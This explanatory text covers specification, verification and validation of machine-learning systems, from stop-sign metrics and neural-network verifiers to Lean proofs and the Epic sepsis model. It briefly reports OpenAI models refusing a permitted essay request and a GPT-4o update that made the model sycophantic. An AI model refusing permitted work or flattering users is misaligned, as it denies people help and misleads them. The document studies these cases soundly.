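The description itself may not match the real roads. *Model Correctness and Accuracy*, a set of slides for Kästner's course, warns that developers may not know the target population early in a project, and that it may drift later. It is also hard to know when a description covers enough. Kuwajima and colleagues cite a catalogue of computer vision hazards with 1,469 entries, and testing them in combination would quickly become unmanageable.

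Berry places this difficulty in the domain assumptions *D* of the requirements formula. He argues that, for a learned model, *D* must include the claim that the learning data are true and representative of the real world. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe a failure of each kind. Some labels in the road videos were untrue, because they marked a vehicle as both approaching and moving away. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some developers used unrepresentative data, with children's chest scans as the comparison group for Covid patients. Their models ended up telling adults from children. A held-out test on scans from the same sources would not have exposed the mistake, because telling adults from children would give the right answers on those scans too.

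Berry's specification *S* consists of the measures, their acceptable values and the facts about the context that justify those values. He illustrates the role of context with a model that looks for stop signs. Given 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign, it returns 400, and 190 of those contain one. Its recall, the share of stop-sign images that it finds, is 190/200 = 95%. Its precision, the share of returned images that are correct, is 190/400 = 47.5%.

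These figures may be acceptable if people will check the output by hand to build a training set, since they have 400 images to look through instead of 1,000. In a self-driving car, the same precision would mean many unnecessary stops and probably some rear-end collisions. The same model, with the same scores, therefore meets the specification for the first use but not for the second.

Berry suggests setting the thresholds at the recall and precision that human experts achieve. He argues that a car whose model matched them would have no more accidents than a human driver. That doesn't seem to follow, because a model with the same recall as people might miss every sign at one busy junction, whereas people might miss an occasional sign almost anywhere. He also leaves the final decision to engineering judgement, for instance when a model narrowly misses one threshold and beats the rest. An engineer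 who weighs up that case is deciding what the specification should have been, rather than comparing the model with it.

### The missing test oracle

To check any of these targets, a tester needs a way to decide whether an output is correct, which software engineers call a test oracle. For the date function, a calendar will do. For the cancer model, the tester could use a radiologist's opinion, which may be wrong; a biopsy, which doctors won't order for everyone; or the patient's later health, which may take years to become clear.

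Berry proposes accepting what humans do as correct and comparing the model with a "gold set" of expert answers. This is often the only practical choice, but it limits what a test can show. If the model detects a tumour that the experts missed, the tester will record an error. Metamorphic relations don't require an expert, but they reveal only inconsistency, so they can miss errors that a model makes consistently.

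The problem is worse for models that write text, because a request for a summary has many good answers. Testers have traditionally compared the model's summary with a human-written reference summary, and they may mark down a good one because its wording differs. *Operationalizing Specifications, In Addition to Test Sets for Evaluating Constrained Generative Models* (2022) treats reference answers as one way of expressing what the user wants, and proposes also testing against broader specifications. For example, a tester might require that every name in a summary also appear in the article. Developers now also use a second language model as the oracle, which is cheap, but the second model's judgments may be wrong.

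### Underspecification

Even with a good oracle, a clear statistical target may leave important behaviour undecided. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same score on held-out data. Similarly, the equation *x* + *y* = 10 has many solutions, so someone who needs *x* to be positive can't rely on a method that could return any of them.

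D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers of the same design, ResNet-50, on the same photographs. They varied only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the model's starting values. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its rank on the pixelated ones.

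The average fell because the models had not been trained on pixelated pictures, which is a familiar problem. The spread between models shows underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with cases where models learn the wrong pattern because of a flaw in the data, such as photographs of skin in which doctors had already drawn ink marks around suspicious patches. Models trained on those photographs would all tend to rely on the ink. The 50 classifiers were trained on identical data and still differed, so a developer could not have used the ordinary test to choose between them.

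This could matter in use, even though few people need to classify heavily pixelated photographs. The same researchers found a similar pattern in ten models for detecting eye disease. The models' results varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data, and a clinic could easily buy such a camera.

Later researchers have looked at what this means for comparisons between models. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, studied claims that one medical-imaging model beats another. The usual calculation allows for chance in the choice of test patients, which shrinks as the test set grows. They added the variation between seeds, *δ*, for each of the models A and B:

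SE² = SE²(patients) + *δ*²(A) + *δ*²(B)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. If *δ* is 1 percentage point for each model, SE can't fall below √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points, however many patients there are. At that minimum, a lead of 1 point leaves roughly a 24% chance that the lower-scoring method is really the better one. In simulations by Sanchez and colleagues, developers needed a lead of more than 3 points to be confident. These figures may be too pessimistic, because the estimate of *δ* comes from datasets with only a few hundred cases, and Sanchez and colleagues expect it to be smaller on large test sets.

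D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding stress tests, which check particular behaviour that the ordinary test leaves open. Each is in effect a further partial specification. Researchers have since used them on medical images, clinical predictions and language tasks, according to *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), which uses doctors' experience to constrain a model for prostate cancer. Stress testing depends on somebody thinking of the right tests, and doctors are more likely than programmers to know which ones matter in a clinic.

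D'Amour and colleagues use "underspecified" to describe what training leaves unsettled, but the word can also describe a user's instructions that leave out what the user wants. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested AI agents on 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining software, varying how clearly the instruction stated the aim and the target. The researchers fixed the safe action for each task in advance, which gave them a reliable oracle. When the target was ambiguous, agents tended to act on the wrong one.

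### Behaviour specifications

Developers of large language models put some of their requirements in a behaviour specification, a written set of rules for how a model should act. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models. The rules range from strict prohibitions to guidance on tone, and developers also use them in training.

These documents weaken Kästner's first premise, because they provide a text to compare with behaviour learned in training. Testing whether a model follows the text is verification, and checking whether the rules are right, complete and consistent is validation. The oracle problem remains, though, because the rules are in ordinary language and two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer complies.

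#### Do models follow their rules?

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 rules that Google researchers wrote in 2022 for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the test prompts, and the researchers kept 20 for each statement, 2,360 in all. A language model then judged whether each answer complied.

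Ahmed and colleagues mainly measured what they call three-way consistency, in which a developer's model answers the prompts and then judges its own answers against the developer's document. They regard this as a minimum standard, since a developer can hardly object that its own model misread its rules. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64.

The researchers deliberately chose prompts that would draw out a mixture of compliant and non-compliant answers, so these scores don't show how often everyday answers follow the rules. The ranking is also not a fair comparison, because each company's models were tested against a different document, and Google's may never have been meant for the Gemini models in the test. A model judging its own answers could also miss the same problems it missed when writing them, although scores averaged over judges from three companies were similar. All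 these models are now out of date, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

One low score reflected a problem with the rule. Under OpenAI's rule on imminent harm, the assistant should try to prevent harm in a dangerous situation, but with a disclaimer, a suggestion to take precautions and generic advice. Several models gave instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and the judges marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues think the models were right to help and the rule was badly worded. The judges may have applied the rule correctly, but training the models to stop explaining CPR would have made them worse.

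#### Are the rules consistent?

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults in the rules themselves. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests in which the two values conflicted. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely cut costs by 50%. After filtering, more than 410,000 scenarios remained.

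Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered questions that each involved a pair of values. Another model scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger of the two as their measure of disagreement. They reasoned that models trained on the same rules should act alike where the rules are clear, so disagreement would point to places where the rules are unclear.

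To test this, Zhang and colleagues took answers from five OpenAI models and had three language models judge them against the Model Spec. All five models failed, meaning that most of the judges found each answer either non-compliant or ambiguous, in 0.7% of the scenarios with low disagreement among the OpenAI models and 9.7% of those with high disagreement. If five quite different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer can satisfy them. The researchers found cases that fit this explanation, in which a request could be either dangerous or legitimate research. Answering would break a safety rule, while refusing would break the rule to "assume best intentions".

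But all five models can also fail because they share a fault. Zhang and colleagues report that every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec calls for presenting views from across the spectrum of opinion. They see a tension between that rule and the one on factual accuracy. The refusals could equally be a failure to follow the Model Spec, which says the assistant should comply in a similar example about a tobacco company. Someone has to read the rules and the answers to tell whether the rules conflict or the models failed to follow them. The researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke conflicts, so 9.7% is not an estimate of how often users encounter such conflicts.

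The judges often disagreed as well. Any two gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. In one disputed case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 passed the resulting course plan because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. Human readers would probably split the same way, so better judges wouldn't settle the matter. OpenAI would have to decide whether omission counts as inaccuracy and rewrite the rule.

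A rule can also be too loose to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, and the judges passed them all. Only some of the models also suggested other ways of staying safe. As with the 50 image classifiers, the specification allowed several behaviours, and something else in training determined which one each model learned. *Mind the Gap* (2026) makes the related point that gaps and conflicts in such documents leave a lot of discretion to the people who rate answers and to the training algorithms.

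### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

In 2018, safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed distinguishing three kinds of specification. The ideal specification describes the system that people would want if they could state their wishes fully. The design specification is what developers use to build the system, such as the reward that a training algorithm is designed to maximise. The revealed specification is the description that best fits what the finished system does.

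A gap between the design and revealed specifications is a failure of verification, while a gap between the ideal and design specifications is a mistake that validation should find. In the CPR case, the models departed from the written rule but came closer to what people would want, so making them follow the rule more closely would have moved them further from the ideal.

For language models, the design specification includes at least the written rules and the training signal, which can conflict. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it more sycophantic, contrary to the company's Model Spec. As Ahmed and colleagues recount, OpenAI attributed the change to poor weighting of the feedback signals used in training. The written rule against flattery was sound, but training rewarded behaviour that broke it. Testing the model against the rules could have caught the problem,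 but OpenAI had to examine the rewards to find the cause.

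## Evidence that a system meets its specification

Once a developer has a specification, even a partial one, somebody has to show that the system meets it. Sometimes a computer program can prove that no input in a given range breaks a rule. More often, testers run the system many times and count the failures. Where nobody knows the right output, testers can compare outputs with each other, and reviewers can read the data and the code. These methods support quite different claims, so the word "verified" in a supplier's report means little until the reader knows which methods the supplier used.

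### Proving that a classifier is robust

Most proofs about neural networks concern local robustness. A classifier *f* is locally robust at an input *x* if no input within a distance *ε* of *x* changes the classification:

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ such that |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for all *i*

If *x* is a photograph, each *x*ᵢ is a brightness value on a scale from 0 to 1. With *ε* = 1/255, each value may move up or down by one step on the scale that most image files use, a change people can't see. A robust classifier can still be wrong, since it may label a picture of a cat as a dog and give every nearby picture the same label.

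Testers can't try all the pictures within *ε*. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and if each can rise, fall or stay the same, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible pictures, a number with more than 1,400 digits. Instead of trying each picture, a program called a verifier calculates limits on the network's output for all of them. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could take, one layer at a time.

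A very small network is enough to show the method. It has two inputs and two hidden units, and its output *y* is the sum of the hidden units:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The function ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose the system raises an alarm whenever *y* is above 0.5. At the input (0.5, 0.2), *y* is 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0, so the alarm sounds. To find out whether it would still sound for every input within *ε* = 0.1, the verifier lets *x*₁ range over [0.4, 0.6] and *x*₂ over [0.1, 0.3]:

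1. *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so *h*₁ lies in [0.1, 0.5].
2. *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and at most 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so *h*₂ lies in [0.5, 0.9].
3. Adding the two ranges puts *y* in [0.6, 1.4].

Since *y* can't fall below 0.6, the alarm sounds throughout the range, and the verifier has proved local robustness at this point.

If the alarm threshold were 0.7, the same calculation would be inconclusive, because its lower bound of 0.6 is below 0.7. The alarm would still always sound. Both hidden units stay positive in this range, so ReLU changes nothing and *y* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + (*x*₁ + *x*₂) = 2*x*₁, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The interval method gives a looser range because it adds the lowest *h*₁, which needs *x*₂ = 0.3, to the lowest *h*₂, which needs *x*₂ = 0.1, and no single input has both. A verifier that returns "unknown" has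 therefore found no fault in the network. To show that a property is false, it needs a counterexample, such as the input (0.4, 0.2) for a threshold of 0.9, where *y* is 0.8.

Better verifiers tighten the limits in two ways. They can carry formulas such as *x*₁ − *x*₂ through the network instead of numbers, so that the *x*₂ terms cancel as they did above. This gives an exact answer here, but only an approximate one when a unit might be either positive or zero. They can also divide the range into pieces and check each one separately. If the verifier cuts the range of *x*₂ into four equal pieces, the interval method gives a lower limit of 0.75 in every piece, which proves the property for a threshold of 0.7. In a network with thousands of inputs or hidden units, the number of pieces can grow too fast for any computer.

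### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool scores by proving the property or finding a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 11 teams and 24 sets. The participants vote on which sets to include, so comparing a tool's success rate across years is not a good way to measure progress.

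The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines formulas with divided ranges. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on five of the sets were:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Disproved | Not settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
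| Classifiers of small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| A classifier of large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties of the largest network but failed on more than a third of the problems about vision transformers, which are over a thousand times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because some of the large network's properties allow only one pixel to change, while the transformer set excludes easy problems.

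Another tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 transformer problems, although it came tenth overall. The organisers marked none of these answers as wrong. But the proposers had also removed pictures for which they could find a counterexample, so this set was unlikely to expose a false proof.

Developers often summarise such proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give figures for two networks on 10,000 small photographs, with *ε* = 2/255 and a time limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The first had an accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A wider version was more accurate, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3%.

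The wider network's lower score seems to reflect the limits of the verifier more than any weakness in the network. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the wider network's pictures, compared with 6.6% of the first network's. Subtracting the certified and timed-out pictures from the correctly classified ones leaves about 11% for each network, and these are presumably the pictures with a counterexample.

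Large language models usually can't be given even a poor certified score. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), an outline for a future standard, describes formal verification of large models as "not generally achievable". One reason, given in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), is that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and parts of words) can receive about 10⁴⁷ different texts of just ten tokens. A verifier that can only submit texts and read the answers might have to try them all.

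This argument doesn't rule out methods that examine the inside of the network, since interval bounds also cover far more inputs than anyone could list. But such methods need a set of inputs with a simple mathematical description, such as "every picture within *ε* of this one". They can't cover "every request for medical advice", because that set has no such description.

The sentence classifiers in the table partly avoid the problem. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The researchers produced many rewordings of a sentence, turned each into a point described by 30 numbers and drew the smallest box containing all the points. The verifier then tried to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A real user may still word the question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

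Verifiers are also software, and they sometimes give wrong answers. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is much harder to check. The competition organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so they include some problems with hidden counterexamples. On one set of these problems, they marked an answer from the winning tool as wrong.

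Rounding can also make a proof unreliable. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, so a proof may not hold for outputs very close to the limit. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small amount, so in principle one tool could correctly prove a property while another earned points for disproving it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the specification exactly, and a counterexample that works only with some tolerance on the output can't overturn another tool's proof.

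### Proofs of AI-written software

Proof is more promising for the programs that language models write. These are ordinary code, so a proof checker can examine them without anyone having to verify the model. A person writes a formal specification, the model writes a program and a proof that the program meets it, and the checker accepts or rejects the proof. If the proof is valid, the program meets the specification even though the model often makes mistakes.

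*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications to test how often a language model can write a program and prove that it meets its specification. On most tasks, a model had five attempts and received the checker's error messages after each failure. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus find many proof steps automatically, while Lean needs the model to supply more of them. The mix of problems also differed between languages, so the rates don't isolate the effect of the language.

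The models in that test are now more than a year old. On a related task, supplying proofs for existing Dafny programs, the success rate had already risen from 68% to 96% within a year.

In the largest example so far, from early 2026, a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean and proved the result correct, according to the project that develops the language (Lean, 2026). De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that the AI had no special training in proving theorems and that the new program also passed the test suite. De Moura is Lean's chief architect and has an interest in the result, but outsiders can examine the code and proofs.

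One of the main theorems is that, for any data smaller than about a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data

This specification leaves out the purpose of compression, which is to make files smaller. Two functions that both return their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem, with a valid one-line proof, but neither would compress anything.

No program could satisfy a rule that the compressed version must always be shorter. There are 2ⁿ different files of *n* bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files, so two different files would have to share a compressed version, and the program couldn't restore both. A more useful rule would require the output to follow the published zlib format, so that other programs can read it. The AI did prove more than the single theorem, including results about parts of the compression method. Functions that did nothing would presumably have failed the test suite.

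Nobody had written any theorems about the part of the program that opens archives, and that part had a bug. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on the program by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of malformed or unusual inputs. An AI agent ran 105 million trials and found no memory errors in the program's own code. However, it produced a 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes of data. The archive code used that figure without checking it, tried to reserve more memory than the computer had, and crashed.

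A second crafted file exposed a bug in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program relies on. The size given in the file was the largest that a 64-bit number can express. This caused an overflow in the runtime's arithmetic, so the runtime set aside only about 23 bytes of memory for the data. The proofs were based on the assumption that the runtime was correct.

The proof checker can be faulty too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents an invalid proof that stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 displayed as checked. The developers have since fixed the bug. Lean's users can also run a proof through several independently written checkers, so that an invalid proof would have to get past all of them.

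The person who writes the specification now has more responsibility. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their own specifications and found a handful that allowed trivial solutions, some because the people who originally wrote them had left things out. *VERINA* (2025), a set of 189 programming problems in Lean, also tests whether models can write specifications. If the same model writes the specification, the program and the proof, a person still has to read the specification, because the proof checker can't test whether it captures what anybody wanted.

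Many developers skip the proof. Researchers built the verifier Vibecheck in two months using the AI tool Claude Code, and it came second in VNN-COMP 2026. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, and the organisers marked none of its answers as wrong. This record is impressive, but it is evidence from testing rather than a proof.

### Counting failure-free trials

The 105 million fuzzing trials do not show how often the zlib program would fail in ordinary use, because the agent chose inputs likely to cause trouble. To estimate a failure rate, testers need trials that resemble the conditions in the specification.

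Suppose the specification calls for a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the formula used earlier for the landings of the Warsaw aircraft. The tester wants enough trials that a system with *p* = 0.001 would get through them all no more than 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

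So the tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure. People usually describe this result as 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This means that the test would wrongly pass a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular system is good enough, because that probability would also depend on what the tester knew beforehand.

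The number of trials needed rises in proportion as the target failure rate falls. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million, the tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If the target is 1 in 1,000 and the tester decides in advance to allow one failure, the requirement rises from 2,995 trials to 4,742.

The tester has to choose the rule before starting. A supplier whose system fails 1 time in 1,000 could repeat the original test 20 times without changing the system and have a 64% chance of at least one clean run to show customers. If the supplier changes the system after a failure, the count should normally restart from zero, because the earlier trials were run on a different system.

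The calculation relies on several assumptions that can easily fail:

- **The trials are independent.** A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 2,995 frames in about 100 seconds. If low sun would blind the camera, it would spoil hundreds of frames together, so a clean recording from one cloudy morning is closer to one trial than to 2,995.
- **The trials come from the specified conditions.** In the targets that Kuwajima and colleagues proposed for a self-driving car, 10% of the test data come from rainy nights. A test of 2,995 cases in those proportions contains about 300 such cases. Even if there are no failures, the tester can only be confident that the rate on rainy nights is below about 1%.
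- **The tester recognises every failure.** If the oracle misses half of them at random, 2,995 apparently clean trials show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 500.

NIST similarly warns that findings about AI systems will often be probabilistic, and that evaluators need samples they can generalise from. A larger sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong conditions.

Trials and proofs also differ in what they establish: random trials estimate how often a system fails, while a proof shows that it never fails within a given range. Suppose a classifier gets the wrong answer for one millionth of the allowed changes to a picture. A tester who tries 2,995 of those changes at random has only about a 0.3% chance of finding the fault, but a verifier can't correctly prove the classifier robust while the fault exists. Such a rare fault may not matter if the changes happen by chance, but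 it matters a great deal if somebody is searching for it.

A proof of local robustness covers only inputs close to one picture. When a developer reports a certified accuracy of 66%, the verifier has proved local robustness for each picture counted in that 66%, but the claim that about 66% of new pictures would also pass is statistical.

### Metamorphic tests

Counting failures requires an oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is correct. When there isn't one, testers can use metamorphic relations, which describe how the output should respond to a change in the input, and check whether the system satisfies them.

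The small network with the alarm can serve as an example again. Suppose that its two inputs are readings from identical sensors, so that swapping them shouldn't affect the output. The tester may have no idea what the correct output for (0.5, 0.2) is, but can run the network both ways:

- For (0.5, 0.2), *y* = ReLU(0.3) + ReLU(0.7) = 1.0.
- For (0.2, 0.5), *y* = ReLU(−0.3) + ReLU(0.7) = 0.7.

If a pair of outputs breaks a sound relation, at least one of them must be wrong, although the test can't identify which. Such tests can also set a lower limit on the number of errors. If 4% of the pairs in a test break the relation, at least 2% of all the outputs are wrong. They can't set an upper limit, because consistent errors pass the test.

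Testers can apply the calculation for clean trials to clean pairs. If 2,995 independent pairs all satisfy the relation, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 pair in 1,000 would break it. This result measures only consistency and sets no limit on the system's error rate.

For some networks, a verifier can try to prove a metamorphic relation. The 2026 version of the format used in VNN-COMP can describe a property that involves two runs of one network, which the older version could not. The 2026 competition included 50 problems on whether collision-avoidance networks are monotonic, meaning that their output never moves the wrong way as an input rises. The best tools found a counterexample to each of the 50. The proposers may have picked properties that they expected to fail, so this result doesn't show how common such faults are, only that verifiers can find them.

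### Traceability and review

Requirements traceability means keeping a record that links each requirement to the parts of the system that carry it out and to the tests that check it. For the train doors, the record would lead from "everybody should be able to leave at a platform" to the rule about a speed of 0, then to the lines of code that apply the rule, and finally to a test. Engineers can start from the requirements to find any that nobody has tested, or from the code to find functions that nobody asked for.

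With a learned model, the record cannot link a requirement to the parameters that meet it, because nobody can point to the ones that recognise pedestrians at night. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, argue that a specification must now cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. Engineers can therefore link a requirement about rainy nights to the training images of rainy nights, the version of the training program and the results on a separate set of test images. If there are no images of rainy nights, the gap in the record will be obvious.

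A complete record is still weak evidence on its own. It shows that the developers considered rainy nights, but the model may have learned little from those images. Working backwards from the model is also much harder, since engineers can't read through millions of parameters looking for behaviour that no requirement calls for.

Measures of how thoroughly tests cover the code lose most of their value for neural networks, because processing a single photograph may run every line of the code. In ordinary software, these measures let testers check whether they have exercised every condition that affects a decision.

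Reviewers can still learn a lot from the code around the model. Suppose the training program reads the colours of each pixel in the order red, green, blue, while the product's camera supplies them as blue, green, red. Nothing crashes, but the model does worse than it did in the laboratory. A tester might take weeks to trace the cause from the errors, but a reviewer comparing the two pieces of code could find it in minutes.

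Reviewing training data is slow, and NIST points out that the data may be partly unavailable or too extensive to review. Reviewers can check a random sample instead, using the same calculation as for failure-free trials. If they check 299 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the labels are wrong. In a collection of a million labeled images, that could still leave almost 10,000 wrong labels.

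## Evidence that a system is fit for its intended use

Proofs, failure-free trials and reviews of training data are ways to check a system against its specification. Finding out whether people can use it for its intended purpose requires a study of what happens when they try, or a reasonable substitute for such a study. Many of the best-documented studies come from medicine, where mistakes can cause serious harm and hospitals keep detailed records.

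### What a validation study must fix

Before the study starts, the people running it have to settle six things:

- who uses the system
- the setting in which they use it
- which cases they bring to it
- what the study compares it with
- which outcome matters
- how much harm is acceptable

A good test result can fail to produce a good outcome because of any one of these.

Researchers often stand in for users when testing a system. Symptom checkers are apps that ask people about their symptoms and advise them on whether to see a doctor. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* describes the first systematic study of their accuracy, from 2015, in which a researcher typed 45 written cases, some from medical textbooks, into each app. Most later studies copied this method. A textbook case includes the details that matter, but a person at home with stomach pain may leave out an important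 one, so an app could do well in the study and still give that person bad advice.

Expert users can also change the result. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors who assess skin conditions each answered 16 questions with help from a language model, without being told that some of its answers or citations would be incorrect. They became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when it was wrong. Testing the model alone would not have shown either effect.

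The choice of cases affects the score even if every case is realistic. A third of the 45 cases in the 2015 study were emergencies, which are presumably much rarer among people who consult an app. An app that is good at recognising emergencies but sends too many people with colds to a doctor would look better in the study than in use.

The setting includes the equipment, the staff and whatever happens after the system gives its output. If a model detects a tumour but the patient waits nine months to see a specialist, the patient gains little from the model's accuracy.

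The study should compare the system with what would happen without it. A correct warning adds nothing if the doctor has already started treatment. A chatbot may be better than no advice but worse than a phone call to a nurse, so whether it looks successful can depend on the comparison chosen.

Researchers often measure something more convenient than the outcome that matters. A screening programme can easily count the tumours it finds, but finding more of them doesn't help if the extra ones would never have made anyone ill. (Benchmark scores are convenient substitutes too.)

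A team needs to set a numerical limit on acceptable harm before the study, because after two years of work on a system it will be tempted to accept whatever level it finds. As with failure-free trials, the study must also be large enough to detect harm at that limit.

### A detector that is mostly wrong

Suppose the specification for a disease detector has two targets. Its sensitivity, the share of ill people for whom it sounds an alarm, must be 90%. Its specificity, the share of healthy people for whom it stays silent, must also be 90%. The developer tests it on a sample in which half the people are ill, and a health service then uses it to screen a population in which 1% are ill. With 10,000 people in each group, the results are:

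| | Test sample | Screened population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ill people | 5,000 | 100 |
| Healthy people | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| True alarms | 4,500 | 90 |
| False alarms | 500 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 8.3% |

The detector meets its specification in both settings. The share of correct alarms falls because there are so many more healthy people to trigger false ones. This share is the detector's precision, which doctors call the positive predictive value (PPV). If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *q* the proportion of people who are ill, then

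PPV = *sq* / [*sq* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)]

For half the alarms in the screened population to be right, only 90 of the 9,900 healthy people could trigger false ones, so the specificity would have to rise to about 99.1%.

As with the stop-sign model, whether 8.3% is good enough depends on the use. Doing 12 cheap blood tests for each ill person found may be worthwhile, but doing 12 operations would not be. Developers often balance their samples because a sample with 1% ill people contains few ill people to learn from. This is fine as long as nobody quotes the 90% to a buyer. *Transforming sepsis management* warns that balancing, the frequency of the disease and the definition of a case all strongly affect the published scores of models that predict sepsis.

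The example may also overstate how well the detector would perform in practice, since it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%. They could fall too if the ill people in the test sample had late-stage disease and those screened in practice did not.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that regularly scores each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which Epic had developed and validated on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

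*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an external validation, which measures a model's performance at places or on people that played no part in its development. The study used records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays.

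Wong and colleagues' main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. They measured 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

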